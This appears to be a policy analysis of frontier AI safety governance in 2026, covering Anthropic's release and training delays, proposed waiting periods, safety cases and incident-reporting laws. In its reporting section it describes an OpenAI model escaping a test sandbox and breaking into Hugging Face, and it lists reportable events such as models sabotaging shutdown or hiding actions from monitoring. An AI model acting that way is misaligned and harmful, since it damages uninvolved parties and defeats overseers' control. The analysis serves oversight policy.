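Anthropic recently delayed or restricted its models in several cases. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as saying that the company had paused the general release of new models because its misuse filters were not good enough for them. It had also limited its employees' use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened monitoring. Separately, it postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the main reasons for the postponement were to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted it.

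Unlike the other rules, waiting doesn't depend on the accuracy of a score or the strength of a filter. It also gives testers time to build better tests. AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy, and a developer that won't wait has to use whatever tests already exist.

Anthropic has made the best-known argument against waiting, which is that if one company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the company that paused loses influence and the ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic has dropped the broader promise to pause that GovAI describes, and now commits to a delay in only two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead with a "highly capable" model and can't yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and Anthropic's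 are weaker.

The definition of "highly capable" limits these commitments further. A model qualifies only if it could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, so an exceptional ability to help make biological weapons would not by itself trigger a promised delay. Anthropic can still pause in other cases and says it would strongly consider doing so.

Anthropic's delays in 2026 suggest that pausing unilaterally harms a company less than the policy implies. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after the announcement. One day's trading is weak evidence of the long-term harm, and a six-week delay is much easier to bear than an open-ended one. The company said it could extend the delay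 if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

A government could reduce the competitive problem by making every developer wait. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable but proposes legal limits on the pace of development. Nolan reports that Amodei wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more powerful model can help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait.

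The difference between these periods affects which tests can be finished. A two-day planning trial fits easily into 14 days, but an eight-week laboratory trial takes 56 days before anyone analyses the results, so it would barely fit into 60. However, the proposed wait applies to using a model for AI research and would not by itself delay a release to customers.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI would like this documentation to resemble the "safety cases" used in aviation and nuclear power, but admits that it can't yet make it as rigorous. A safety case would at least force a developer to state how much its argument for safety depends on low test scores.

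According to the Internet Governance Project (2026), a US executive order from June told agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of confidential access before releasing such a model to other trusted partners. Because the benchmark is classified, outsiders can't judge how much underestimation the government is accepting.

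### Reporting harm caused by a test

Outsiders can't judge whether a company chose the right rule if they never learn that its tests harmed someone. In July, Bailey (2026) wrote in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* that the attack on Hugging Face would not have triggered reporting under the frontier AI laws of California, Illinois or New York. The Illinois and New York laws take effect only in January 2027. California's law already requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but most of the definition of such incidents concerns death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm, and the attack caused none of these. The authorities first heard about the break-in from Hugging Face, which reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible.

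California's definition also includes a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. Bailey wrote a month before OpenAI published its technical report. Lawyers could now argue about whether the agents' conduct fits the definition, but a duty to report shouldn't depend on settling that.

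A proposed federal law could leave a similar gap. On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to slow down, suspend or shut off their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* lists the events they would have to report: at least ten deaths, $100 million in damage, sabotage of a shutdown instruction, a model hiding its abilities or actions from monitoring, and loss of control. Developers would have to report these events only if they happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing".

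There is a good reason to exempt test runs from reporting. Testers deliberately provoke deception and sabotage, and some simulations produce severely harmful actions in most runs. Reporting every such run would overwhelm regulators with events that harmed nobody, and might discourage companies from testing at all.

But the attack on Hugging Face began in a structured test and did its damage outside the test, and the quoted wording doesn't make clear whether the exemption depends on where an incident starts or where the damage occurs. The draft is dated 13 July, before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, so its drafters probably did not have such a case in mind. A better exemption would cover whatever stays inside the test and end as soon as the model reaches a system or person the tester had no permission to involve. The bill would also need a lower damage threshold, since few accidents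 of this kind will cost $100 million.

Outside auditors could find problems that companies don't have to report. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. Under it, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported this month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may have to choose their auditors before they know what the auditors will check.

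Anthropic has gone further by giving evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture "employee-like access", according to Johnson. They could use it to check whether a sandbox was sealed, whether the elicitation matched a realistic attacker's effort, and whether the company's earlier estimates were too low. But Anthropic hasn't set a limit on how much danger its evaluations may miss, so the evaluators could not check whether it had exceeded one.
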